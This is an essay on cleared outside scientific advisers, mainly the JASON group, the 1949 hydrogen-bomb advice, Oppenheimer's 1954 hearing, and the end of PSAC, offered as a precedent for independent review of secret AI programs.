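# Cleared outside scientific advisers such as JASON as a precedent for reviewing secret AI

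## What cleared outside advisers are and how JASON works

A cleared outside adviser is a scientist who advises the government on secret programs without working for it, and who holds a security clearance, which permits access to secret information. The United States has used such advisers since the 1940s, when some of the university physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb stayed on to advise the officials in charge of it. The best known belong to JASON, a group of a few dozen academics that has advised US agencies since 1960. Its members, called Jasons, choose new members themselves and spend part of each summer working on technical questions from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies.

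Governments clear outsiders to review secret work because secrecy blocks the usual ways of catching mistakes. When a university laboratory announces a result, journal referees read the paper, rival groups try to repeat the experiment, and reporters look for critics. A secret program has no outside referees or rivals, and the press may not know it exists. Most of the people who could find an error have jobs that depend on there being none. In *JASON past, present, and future*, the science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011) reports that JASON's members see this as their niche. Small, isolated communities of government scientists do classified work that can't be sent out for peer review, and so they risk "straying out of the realm of reality". JASON's members have an interest in this argument, so it deserves some discount, but it is plausible. It applies equally to AI that a state has classified or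 that a company keeps from outside view. Cleared advisers are one of the few arrangements for addressing the problem that have a long record.

### Clearance, need to know and the power to act

US clearances come in levels based on the harm a leak would do to national security. Confidential covers information whose leak would cause "damage", Secret "serious damage", and Top Secret "exceptionally grave damage". Before an agency grants a clearance, investigators look into the candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past. The Department of Energy has its own clearances for nuclear weapons data, and the most sensitive programs are kept in separate compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access.

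A clearance alone does not give an adviser access to secret information. The adviser must also have a need to know, meaning that they require the particular information for a task. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, someone within the executive branch decides whether they do. In practice, the officials who hold the secret usually have a large say in who sees it. An adviser can therefore have a Top Secret clearance for twenty years without hearing of a given program, and so be unable to ask about it. The public radio station WAMC carried a 2019 report that the Jasons have clearances "that let them work on any problem". That fairly describes their eligibility, but what they see in any one study still depends on the agency that commissioned it.

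Cleared scientists sign an agreement not to disclose what they learn and can be prosecuted if they break it, so they can share an alarming finding only with other people who have clearance and a need to know. The government can also revoke their clearance.

Advisers can see a program without having any power over it. They make recommendations, which the agency may ignore. Inspectors have a right of access. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear plants under agreements that the host states have signed, and an inspector general inside a US department has a legal right to see its records. Regulators can forbid an activity, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it refuses a license to a civilian reactor. JASON is only an adviser, so it cannot enter a program uninvited or halt one it thinks hopeless. According to Finkbeiner, Congress has at times withheld new money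 from a nuclear stockpile program until JASON had reviewed it, but even then the program's managers did not need a favorable review.

### How the Jasons came together

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Manhattan Project physicists who had built the atomic bomb were aging, and the Pentagon badly wanted younger ones, who knew they were in demand. According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), many academics were more than doubling their salaries with summer consulting for the Defense Department, but the jobs came through defense contractors, which made twice as much from the work as the physicists did. A few physicists at Berkeley decided to bypass the contractors and set up their own company, Theoretical Physics Incorporated.

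JASON began instead as a standing summer study, funded by the Pentagon through a nonprofit, the Institute for Defense Analyses. Around twenty physicists, most of them theorists, joined in January 1960. The Pentagon called the venture Project Sunrise. Mildred Goldberger, who was married to one of the founders, thought this bland and proposed Jason, after the hero of the Greek myth. The name is therefore not an acronym, although people have invented several expansions for it.

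JASON's independence partly reflects its commercial beginning. Its founders wanted to deal with the government on their own terms, without a defense firm in between. They did not set out to police the Pentagon, and they welcomed its money.

### Members, calendar and money

JASON's own management issues every invitation to join. Sponsors, the agencies that commission, pay for and receive its studies, do not appoint that management. Members stay for as long as they like, as active members or senior advisers, unless the management asks them to leave. When the biochemist Gerald Joyce was about to become head in 2011, he had belonged for fourteen years, which was still below the median, according to Finkbeiner. Joyce thought it took about that long to learn how things are done. Long membership gives sponsors advisers who remember past work after the sponsors' own officials have moved on. The drawback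 is that a group that chooses its own members tends to keep choosing similar people. JASON took in other disciplines only after "some acrimony" in the 1970s, and in 2011 half of its members were still physicists and a tenth were women.

Estimates of JASON's membership vary. Finkbeiner gave 30 to 40 in 2011, and *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, published by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gave about 40 in 2019. But Finkbeiner interviewed 36 Jasons for her 2006 history of the group, and the Federation of American Scientists reported her estimate that this was "roughly half of the membership", which implies about 70 members. The larger figure probably includes the senior advisers. Outsiders can't settle the number because JASON publishes no list of members, and in 2019 only the chair and vice chair publicly acknowledged belonging.

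The working year runs roughly as follows.

1. In spring the Jasons meet their sponsors, who present the problems they would like to have studied. The two sides negotiate the wording. A question has to be well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and the answer has to rest on equations and arguments from scientific first principles. The Jasons do not take questions of policy and have tried to steer sponsors away from social science.
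2. For six weeks in summer they gather in La Jolla, a district of San Diego. Small teams hear briefings from the program's own people, read classified documents, do calculations, and argue.
3. Jasons who did not write a report read the draft and criticize it. This is the group's substitute for peer review. The critics have clearances and, with luck, no stake in the program, though they do share the training and habits of the authors.
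4. The report goes to the sponsor by 1 October, the day on which the federal government's fiscal year begins.

The last date is best read as the end of the Jasons' own work. Public versions often come out much later. For example, a study for the Census Bureau has a 2019 report number but is dated April 2020. When a sponsor is in a hurry, the Jasons can write a short letter report, as they did in September 2020 on how large satellite constellations would affect astronomy, two months before the full study.

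The Jasons have held their summer study on the premises of General Atomics, a defense contractor, because classified discussion requires secure rooms. This means that scientists who judge weapons programs are guests of a company that earns part of its income from such programs. The evidence that the company has influenced them is thin, and one case points the other way. General Atomics has built rail guns, which fire projectiles by electric current, yet on JASON's advice the Pentagon killed an Army project to put a rail gun on a tank.

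By Finkbeiner's account, Jasons earned $850 a day in 2004 and could have made ten times as much consulting for industry. A full summer of six five-day weeks would have paid about $25,500, which is good money for a professor but far less than these professors could earn elsewhere. Jasons also say they come because they enjoy one another's company and the novelty of the problems, and because they care about the country's security. Full attendance is difficult because a scientist who runs a laboratory loses a good deal of research by spending six weeks away every summer. Some Jasons come four days a week, or every other year.

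The group as a whole is cheap. Leone (2019), in *NNSA Deciding What to Pay JASON in New Contract*, put the contract at about $6 million in fiscal 2017. In 2019, POGO put it at about $7 million a year for 12 to 15 reports, or around half a million dollars a report. Costs have risen since. The 2021 contract has a ceiling of about $47 million, and agencies had committed $46.0 million of this by March 2026, a little over $9 million a year, according to the procurement database HigherGov (*HQ003421D0010*). That month's order for program management allows up to $7,016,740 for one year (HigherGov, *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078*).

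The government pays for JASON's work through MITRE, a nonprofit corporation that runs federally funded research centers, because JASON is not a company and cannot easily sign a government contract. MITRE provides "management and logistics support", in the official wording quoted in Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save JASON advisory group* (2019). JASON brought in less than half a percent of MITRE's revenue in fiscal 2017, so MITRE has little financial reason to influence the Jasons' findings or to defend the group. Nearly all the rest of its revenue comes from running research centers for the government. The 2021 contract drew one bid. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* (2026) shows that in May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for a contractor for the period after 27 August, when the current contract stops taking orders. The notice, which G2Xchange reproduces,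 would limit bidding to university-affiliated and federally funded research centers "due to the need for unbiased research". It is unclear whether a new contract was in place when the old one ran out.

### Who owns the report

The sponsor pays for the study, receives it, and decides who else may read it. It can act on the advice, publish it, classify it, or set it aside. Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a public list of several dozen studies, includes some reports in full, others with passages blacked out, others only as an executive summary, and a 2014 study of Arctic radar only as an abstract. A 2018 report on satellite performance, written for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, was originally unclassified but marked for official use only. The government classified it when someone requested it under the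 Freedom of Information Act.

Estimates of how much of JASON's work is secret vary with the definition of secrecy. Finkbeiner reported in 2011 that half to three-quarters of the studies were classified. The Federation of American Scientists' list describes about half of the reports as unclassified, while its December 2020 article *JASON Abides* counts a majority as "classified or otherwise restricted from public release". These estimates are roughly consistent, because an unclassified report can still be kept inside the government.

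JASON's influence is hard to measure, even from within. The group does not formally track what becomes of its studies, and the effects of most are hidden in classified programs or hard to trace through ordinary government decisions. The Jasons speculate that they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that would never have worked. They may well be right, but no outsider can verify the figure, and the sponsors who could help prefer to speak in generalities. Most of the cases historians can examine were leaked, declassified, or publicly disputed, so these cases are a skewed sample, probably more dramatic than the typical study.

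### The law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs most bodies that advise US agencies. Congress passed it because it suspected that officials were taking private advice from interested parties. A committee under the act needs a charter, which lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents. The agency announces meetings in advance, and the public may attend and read the papers. An agency official approves the agenda, attends the meeting, and can adjourn it. To protect secrets, the act lets committees close sessions that deal with classified matters and exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency.

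The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to JASON only if the President or an agency has "established or utilized" the group to get advice. In 1989 the Supreme Court read "utilized" narrowly in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*. The following year, in *Food Chemical News v. Young*, a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover an expert panel convened under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The court reasoned that the contractor, a private scientific federation, had set up the panel and the agency did not manage it.

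JASON fits that pattern fairly well. It created itself and picks its own members, and a contractor stands between it and the agencies. U.S. Congress, in *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), a section of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, calls the group "independent, private" and does not mention FACA. But the same section directs the Secretary of Defense to seek to engage the Jasons as "advisory personnel" on an "ongoing basis", and sixty years of work for one department looks more like a standing committee than a panel convened once to consider a question about food. The courts do not seem to have ruled on JASON itself. In practice it operates without a charter, public meetings or a published roll of members.

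Because JASON operates outside FACA, nobody outside the group can check its members for conflicts of interest or object that a study team represents only one school of thought. But agency officials also can't write its agenda or end its meetings, as they could under the act. If a sponsor chose the members and ran the meetings, the legal argument for leaving JASON outside FACA would largely fail. Congress reached a compromise for panels of the National Academy of Sciences. When a court found in 1997 that the act covered them, Congress exempted them from most of it but required the academy to publish the names of proposed panelists, invite comments on them, and disclose unavoidable conflicts of interest.

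### Capture, challenge and five questions

Two terms, capture and independent challenge, help in judging any such body. A reviewer is captured when its questions, members or conclusions follow the interests of the organization under review. This can happen without dishonesty, since a panel of honest experts who all made their careers in missile defense may never think to ask whether missile defense works. Independent challenge is a finding that the sponsor did not want, reached with full access and delivered to someone who can act on it. An outsider's unwelcome report based on newspaper clippings does not meet this definition, and neither does an insider's well-informed report that goes no further than the office it criticizes.

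People within a sponsoring agency seldom all agree, though. One official described to Finkbeiner a hypothetical agency director whose favored technology does not work. The agency's own science board is too polite to condemn it and recommends more research, so the director turns to JASON, which is "like throwing raw meat to a lion". The people who run the program would not welcome JASON's finding, but their boss would. Sponsors also told her that they do not ask JASON unless they really want the answer. If so, JASON reviews programs that somebody in authority already doubts, and it may never review a program whose whole chain of command is satisfied.

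Independent advisers can still be wrong, as the Federation of American Scientists concedes in its defense of JASON, but independence removes one reason for error. How independent a body is depends mostly on the answers to five questions, which also apply to the advisers who came before JASON and to those in other fields.

1. Who chose the members? JASON's self-selection keeps a sponsor from filling a study with friends. The usual practice is different. In July 2026, as Smith (2026), in *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*, reports, the Air Force named scientists from universities, national laboratories and defense companies such as RTX to a board that advises it; the secretary of the Air Force had nominated them and the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, had approved them. Such people may know more about aircraft than any Jason does. They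 also owe their seats to the department they advise.

2. Who set the question? Where the federation's list of JASON reports mentions how a study began, an agency had nearly always asked for it. The rare exception is a 2020 study of how universities could reopen laboratories during the COVID-19 pandemic, for which JASON "charged itself", and that subject involved no secrets. A sponsor with something to hide need not forbid a study or tamper with its results. It can ask whether a component meets its specification and leave the specification alone.

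3. What could they see? Access can mean the raw test data and an hour alone with the engineers, or it can mean a set of slides that the program office has prepared. Both count as a briefing on paper. It also matters whether the reviewers could ask for more once they had understood what they were looking at.

4. Who controlled the report? If the only copy goes to the office that runs the program, that office can bury it. A second reader changes this, and the second reader is usually Congress or an official higher up. JASON's sponsors decide about distribution case by case, although since 2019 the law has required the Pentagon to send the defense committees a yearly summary of what the group has studied and spent.

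5. Who could end the arrangement? Sponsors have tried to end JASON's, in 2002 after a dispute over members and again in 2019. Congress now requires the Secretary of Defense to give 180 days' notice before terminating it, along with a report on where else the government could get comparable advice. Many boards have no such cushion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed every member of the Defense Policy Board, a panel that advises on strategy, in April 2025, and La Opinión's *El Pentágono, luego de un año, anuncia una nueva Junta de Política* (2026) reports that he named their fifteen successors only in June 2026. A threat of this kind can work without anyone carrying it out, because advisers who want to be asked back know who does the asking.

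## Advisers who were overruled and removed, 1949 to 1973

Officials had removed scientific advisers long before anyone tried to end JASON. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission, the civilian agency that built US nuclear weapons, revoked his security clearance. In 1973 President Nixon abolished the committee of scientists that had advised presidents since 1957, after several of its members and consultants had testified against his programs. Both episodes are remembered as cases of advisers punished for their honesty, and the evidence supports much of that account but not all of it.

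### The 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb

The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, consisted of nine scientists and engineers whom the president appointed to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some physicists and officials, among them Edward Teller and the commissioner Lewis Strauss, urged an all-out effort to build a far larger weapon, known as the Super. The commission asked the committee for its opinion. Eight members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October; the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the commission's intelligence staff and the State Department before writing their report.

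An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. The Super would use such a bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium is hard to ignite, so the design also needed tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that conditions inside the bomb were too extreme and unfamiliar for theory alone to show whether it would work. That would take a full test, and perhaps many. The members still put the chance of a working weapon within five years at better than even. Once the ignition problem was solved, designers could keep adding deuterium, which is cheap, until the bomb was as large as its carrier allowed. The committee expected explosions some hundreds of times larger than those of existing bombs, with damage over hundreds of square miles, but could not tell whether the Super would do more damage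 per dollar.

The moral argument was that the weapon would destroy hundreds of square miles, more than any military target covers, so using it would mean killing enormous numbers of civilians. All eight members opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should bind itself. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, James Conant and Lee DuBridge, signed an annex that called for an unconditional commitment that "a super bomb should never be produced". They recognized that the Soviets might build one anyway, but argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

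Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex in harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their policy was more conditional. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons, and they thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

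The scientists could not answer the commission with physics alone, because it had asked whether it should start an all-out program. Critics could object that they strayed into ethics, the trouble JASON later tried to avoid by declining questions of policy. But the members did not bend their physics to suit their recommendation. They could have tried to stop the Super by calling it hopeless, and few people were in a position to contradict them. They also did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they urged the commission to consider producing more fissionable material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

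Whether their advice was an independent challenge depends on who counts as the sponsor. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, to whom they addressed the report, opposed the Super, while Strauss and the Joint Chiefs did not. The commissioners split three to two, and in a report reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* they told President Truman that the commission could not settle the question. Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense to advise him. The scientists' case reached him through Lilienthal, who was outnumbered, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

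Later events partly supported both sides. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Teller's work in 1951 showed that the bomb was feasible, and Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviets would make one sooner or later. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, well within the committee's five-year estimate. The Soviets tested a smaller thermonuclear device in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, although the majority had thought it "by no means certain" that they would have one within a decade. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), still judged the committee's advice basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up without much danger. York had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, so he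 knew the technology, but by 1975 he was also a prominent critic of the arms race, and his claim about waiting cannot be tested.

### The hearing of 1954

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but kept a consultant's contract and his clearance. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended the clearance and sent him a letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Communist relatives and friends, and a false story he had told army security officers during the war. The last concerned his advice. The commission accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb, continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision, and showing the 1949 annexes to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project.

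A board of three heard the case behind closed doors in April and May 1954. Roger Robb, who presented the case against Oppenheimer, could use secret papers from Oppenheimer's years as an adviser, which Oppenheimer's own lawyers could not see because they had no clearance. Robb used the 1949 report mainly to make Oppenheimer, the committee's chairman, look evasive. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Robb then read him the sentence from the annex he had signed and asked whether it opposed only a crash program. "No," Oppenheimer answered. "It opposed the program." Robb next turned to Oppenheimer's claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. He produced a letter that Seaborg, who was absent from the meeting, had sent Oppenheimer beforehand,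 saying he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

All three board members thought Oppenheimer loyal, but they voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority wrote that they found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, the day before his contract was due to expire. The majority of commissioners said they relied on his character and associations, not on his opinions about the bomb. Rabi had told the board that the proceeding was unnecessary: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period."

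The wording of the charges, Robb's questions and Strauss's part in the 1949 dispute all suggest that the hearing punished Oppenheimer for his advice. But none of the other seven signers lost a clearance over the report, and three of them, Oliver Buckley, DuBridge and Rabi, later chaired the government's Science Advisory Committee in turn between 1951 and 1957. Oppenheimer differed from them in his Communist associations and his wartime lie, which would have caused him trouble in 1954 whatever he had thought about the Super. His advice probably made him powerful enemies, who could then use his file against him. That should worry other advisers too, because the government holds a file on everyone it clears, and an official who dislikes a recommendation could reopen the adviser's file instead of refuting the advice.

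In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. Her department had inherited the commission's weapons work. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said that the commission had followed a flawed process that violated its own regulations, and that more evidence of bias had since come to light.

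### A committee inside the White House

Science advisers gained a good deal of power after Sputnik. In November 1957 President Eisenhower moved the Science Advisory Committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, or PSAC, and made James Killian, the president of MIT, its chairman and his full-time science adviser. PSAC's eighteen members served staggered four-year terms and met for two days a month. Its panels drew in several hundred more scientists. According to the *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an appendix to a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, PSAC's main purpose was to check the sometimes self-serving recommendations that agencies sent to the president.

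Under this arrangement, unlike that of most advisory bodies, the agency that wanted a weapon did not commission the review of it, and the reviewers reported to someone who could overrule the agency. They also saw secret work at an early stage. In a secret summary of its first eighteen months, the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) listed a study it had suggested of whether electrons trapped in the earth's magnetic field could have a military use. Their access still had limits. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, told the journalist Elinor Langer that he had to fight hard to learn about US electronic spying missions that crossed the Soviet border (*Presidential Advisors*, 1971).

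PSAC's advice influenced its first two presidents. Eisenhower consulted it and then declined to deploy a defense against ballistic missiles. Kennedy attacked that decision during the 1960 campaign but made the same one after his own advisers explained the technology to him. The committee kept these disputes with the Pentagon entirely secret. Under President Johnson, its members kept their access but lost much of their influence. They had opposed him over crewed spaceflight and the supersonic airliner when he was vice president, and the Vietnam War made relations worse.

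In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who opposed missile defense, invited all current and former presidential science advisers and Pentagon directors of research to tell President Johnson what they thought of it. According to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), all of them except John Foster, then the research director, advised against it. Johnson approved a "light" system against Chinese missiles anyway. When McNamara announced it, he said the scientists opposed a heavy system against Soviet missiles but did not mention that all but Foster had opposed the light one too.

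### Going public

In March 1969 Nixon kept most of Johnson's missile defense system, renamed it Safeguard, and made protecting American missile silos its main task. By Primack and von Hippel's account, nearly every member of the President's Science Advisory Committee thought the system was senseless, and the administration asked them not to say so publicly. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to endorse a very limited deployment and testified to the Senate. Former members and advisers, including Killian, York and Hans Bethe, testified against the system.

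Officials then claimed the support of sitting advisers. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, told senators that he had discussed the system with an independent scientist, Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that they had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought the deployment unwise. The Pentagon also listed PSAC among the bodies it had consulted, although it did not consult PSAC until three days after Nixon announced his decision. In 1970 Foster told the senators that a panel he had convened, which included opponents of the system, had found that the equipment would "do the job". Two panel members, Sidney Drell and JASON co-founder Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the subcommittee's chairman that the panel had not found this. The report, when the Pentagon released it, showed that the panel thought a more cost-effective defense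 of the silos was possible and could not agree about defending cities against China.

Primack and von Hippel wanted more scientists to speak out, and their account reflects that. But they take these episodes from the hearing transcripts, where the advisers contradicted the officials under their own names. In an earlier article, von Hippel and Primack (1972) described such episodes as devices the executive branch uses to exploit its scientific advisers politically while concealing much of their advice.

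The supersonic airliner gave PSAC's critics in the White House a second grievance. Kennedy had committed the government to the project in 1963. By 1969 the design's weight had grown from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and its sonic boom had grown too. Nixon commissioned two reviews. One was by a panel under Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, and it recommended ending government support. Nixon went ahead with the project and kept the Garwin report secret.

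DuBridge was by now Nixon's science adviser. In March 1969 he had written that the government should not subsidize a plane with neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. A year later he told one congressman that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that Garwin's report was highly critical, and explained himself to another by saying "I am a soldier". When he signed the annex against the Super in 1949, he was a part-time adviser with a university to run, whereas in 1970 he was a presidential aide.

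Because DuBridge had mentioned the report in public, several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He gave his own analysis without discussing the report. He said that each time Boeing missed a specification in its contract, the Federal Aviation Administration issued an easier one. He also calculated that the plane would make as much noise at takeoff as fifty jumbo jets. In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the plane, and the program ended the following spring. In *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of their book, Primack and von Hippel say that Garwin's service in the executive branch helped bring attention to his views, but that the most effective scientist in the campaign was perhaps William Shurcliff, who worked only from public information.

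Shurcliff helped administer an accelerator laboratory and ran a citizens' league against the sonic boom in the evenings and on weekends. He did not need a clearance because the airliner was a civilian project, and an outsider could work out its noise and cost from published figures. Doing the same for a missile warhead would have been much harder for an outsider.

### Why Nixon abolished the committee

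PSAC met in the fall of 1972 to discuss how to improve its relations with the president, and its members learned there that they had been dismissed. Guyford Stever (2002), in *In War and Peace*, recalls arriving late and meeting them on their way out. "We've been fired," said Luis Alvarez, a physicist who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and testified against Oppenheimer in 1954. On 26 January 1973 Nixon announced a reorganization that also abolished the science adviser's office and staff. Congress did not object within the 60 days it was allowed. Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation, took over some of the duties.

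Stever says people always blamed public dissent over missile defense and the airliner, and he accepts that as an immediate reason for the decision. He writes that the White House could not bear even the committee's name. When he told Treasury Secretary George Shultz and the budget director, Roy Ash, that the president still needed something like PSAC, they answered that it would not happen. At the time, the Federation of American Scientists also attributed the decision to PSAC's scientists "calling the shots as they see them", according to Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels*.

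The administration said the science office had succeeded so well that the agencies could now coordinate their research themselves. William Baker, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave the press this explanation as chairman of a council of scientists who supported Nixon. It is hard to accept as the whole story, because PSAC existed to address the problem that agencies are poor judges of their own projects, and the reorganization moved its defense work to the National Security Council and the Pentagon.

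But there are good reasons to doubt that Nixon abolished the committee simply to punish dissent. The most damaging testimony came in 1969 and 1970, more than two years before he abolished it. Members served four-year terms, so by the end of 1972 Nixon had been able to fill nearly every seat, and he could have replaced particular critics when their terms ended. He also abolished the science adviser's office, even though DuBridge had defended the airliner against his own earlier judgment and his successor, Edward David, had campaigned for it. The same plan abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which had not embarrassed the president over missile defense.

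Stever calls it simplistic to blame the missile dispute and stresses a slower change. When Kennedy's national security adviser enlarged his staff, defense questions began moving to it. The science office took on food, pollution and energy, where physicists had less authority and the answers were less clear. Johnson had already lost confidence in the office. One former PSAC member told Physics Today that the new arrangement might work better for civilian research, because Stever would report through Shultz, who had real power over the economy.

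Dissent probably explains why the White House did not want a similar body to replace PSAC, and the committee's decline explains why Nixon lost so little by abolishing it. The two causes are hard to separate, because lost influence had helped to produce the public dissent. Wiesner told Langer that once Johnson was estranged from his scientists, they had to take the battle elsewhere. PSAC's members had less reason to go to the Senate when a president listened to them. Stever is a good witness to the mood of the White House, but he took no part in the decision and heard about his new duties from Shultz only after it was made.

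### Whether a cleared adviser may dissent in public

The law forbids a cleared adviser to disclose classified facts, and custom also forbids public disagreement with the administration the adviser serves, even when the argument uses only public facts. In 1968 Bethe and Garwin broke the custom without breaking the law by publishing an article in *Scientific American* on why a missile defense of American cities would fail. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin calls the article a public summary of work they had done on PSAC panels. The Defense Department cleared it for publication only after they insisted.

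Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's second science adviser, told Langer that hardly any scientist with access to secrets spoke publicly about security matters before 1963, when the Senate considered a treaty to ban most nuclear tests. Even then he had qualms about testifying, although he was testifying for the administration. Colleagues later criticized Garwin for testifying against an administration. Wiesner thought full-time officials should resign if they wanted to fight a policy, but he did not think anyone should silence part-time advisers.

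In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, Primack and von Hippel dispute the usual arguments for advisers staying silent. Some advisers compare themselves to lawyers, who owe their clients confidentiality, but Primack and von Hippel object that this makes Congress and the public the opposing side. Others say that the voters elected the president to decide, so an adviser has done enough once the president is well informed. Primack and von Hippel reply that citizens cannot judge a president's decisions if officials hide the reasons for them.

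A more practical argument is that an adviser who speaks out once will lose influence with officials and be replaced by someone more obliging. The two authors think advisers overrate the influence they save by staying quiet, because an adviser knows how hard the present fight is and can only imagine the next one, which always looks easier. That is shrewd, but a president who expects his advisers to appear before the Senate may still stop asking them awkward questions, and Nixon's treatment of PSAC suggests that this worry is realistic. Much later, past and present science advisers met in Boston to discuss how to restore something like PSAC. *Mr. President, What About...?*, a report on the meeting in The Scientist, described the same bind, in which advice has to stay confidential to be useful but the advisers' authority comes from the public's trust in their expertise.

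In the missile debate, Packard and Foster could claim the support of scientists who disagreed with them because those scientists were supposed to say nothing. So advisers need, at a minimum, to be free to correct false accounts of their own advice. Panofsky, Drell and Goldberger needed no broader justification for coming forward. Primack and von Hippel want advisers to have a wider duty to warn the public of any policy that threatens its health or welfare. That duty would leave far more to the adviser's judgment and be much harder to reconcile with advising a president in private.

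Oppenheimer's example may have taught later advisers to hold back. Their silence before 1963 fits that idea, but it also fits the habits of secrecy they had brought with them from the war. They did not hold back much inside the government, where PSAC repeatedly opposed the Pentagon under Eisenhower and Kennedy. There is better evidence that they were cautious in public. In the cases that Primack and von Hippel studied, advisers directly contradicted officials only when the officials had misquoted them by name. Advisers who kept quiet left no testimony, so the extent of this caution is unknown. Public caution would not have protected Oppenheimer, because he had given his advice in secret to the body that asked for it, and Robb read it back to him from a classified file.

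Garwin suffered much less and went on advising the government for decades. In the 1990s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Advising national governments*, he had an immense influence on studies of surplus plutonium and nuclear policy that the White House and the Pentagon read closely. He lost at least one post after George W. Bush took office in 2001, when the administration dismissed the whole State Department arms control panel that he chaired, as he told the Union of Concerned Scientists in *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001). He could also take risks more easily than most advisers because IBM paid his salary. Many of the scientists who sat beside him ran laboratories that depended on government money, so any quarrel would have hurt their staff too.

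## JASON in the Vietnam War

During six weeks in the summer of 1966, members of JASON did two pieces of secret work on the Vietnam War. Four of them began a report in which they argued that nuclear weapons would not help the United States there. Others designed a system of mines, sensors and aircraft to cut off North Vietnam's supply routes, and the Pentagon built it. The scientists who had advised against the hydrogen bomb and missile defense mostly wanted officials not to build something. JASON members were now both giving that kind of advice and designing a weapon.

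North Vietnam sent soldiers and supplies south through a few mountain passes and down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths in Laos. American aircraft had been bombing the North since early 1965, in Operation Rolling Thunder, without stopping the traffic. In *An Insider's Account*, Seymour Deitchman, a defense analyst who gave the Jasons technical support that summer, recalls that the seemingly endless bombing troubled them and that they hoped to find the country a way out. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, helped them ask Defense Secretary Robert McNamara whether he would welcome a study, and McNamara said he would. As Deitchman remembers it, the Jasons set out to study whether the bombing was working, whether a barrier could replace it, and whether nuclear weapons could close the passes.

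### Who asked about nuclear weapons

The physicists Freeman Dyson, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright and the chemist Robert Gomer took up the nuclear question. Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, traced the study to a party in the spring of 1966, where a senior officer with access to President Johnson said it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" to keep the other side guessing. Dyson could not tell whether he was joking. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, Dyson had identified the speaker as Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Weinberg remembered a rumor that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing for nuclear weapons. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein credits Gomer with taking the initiative.

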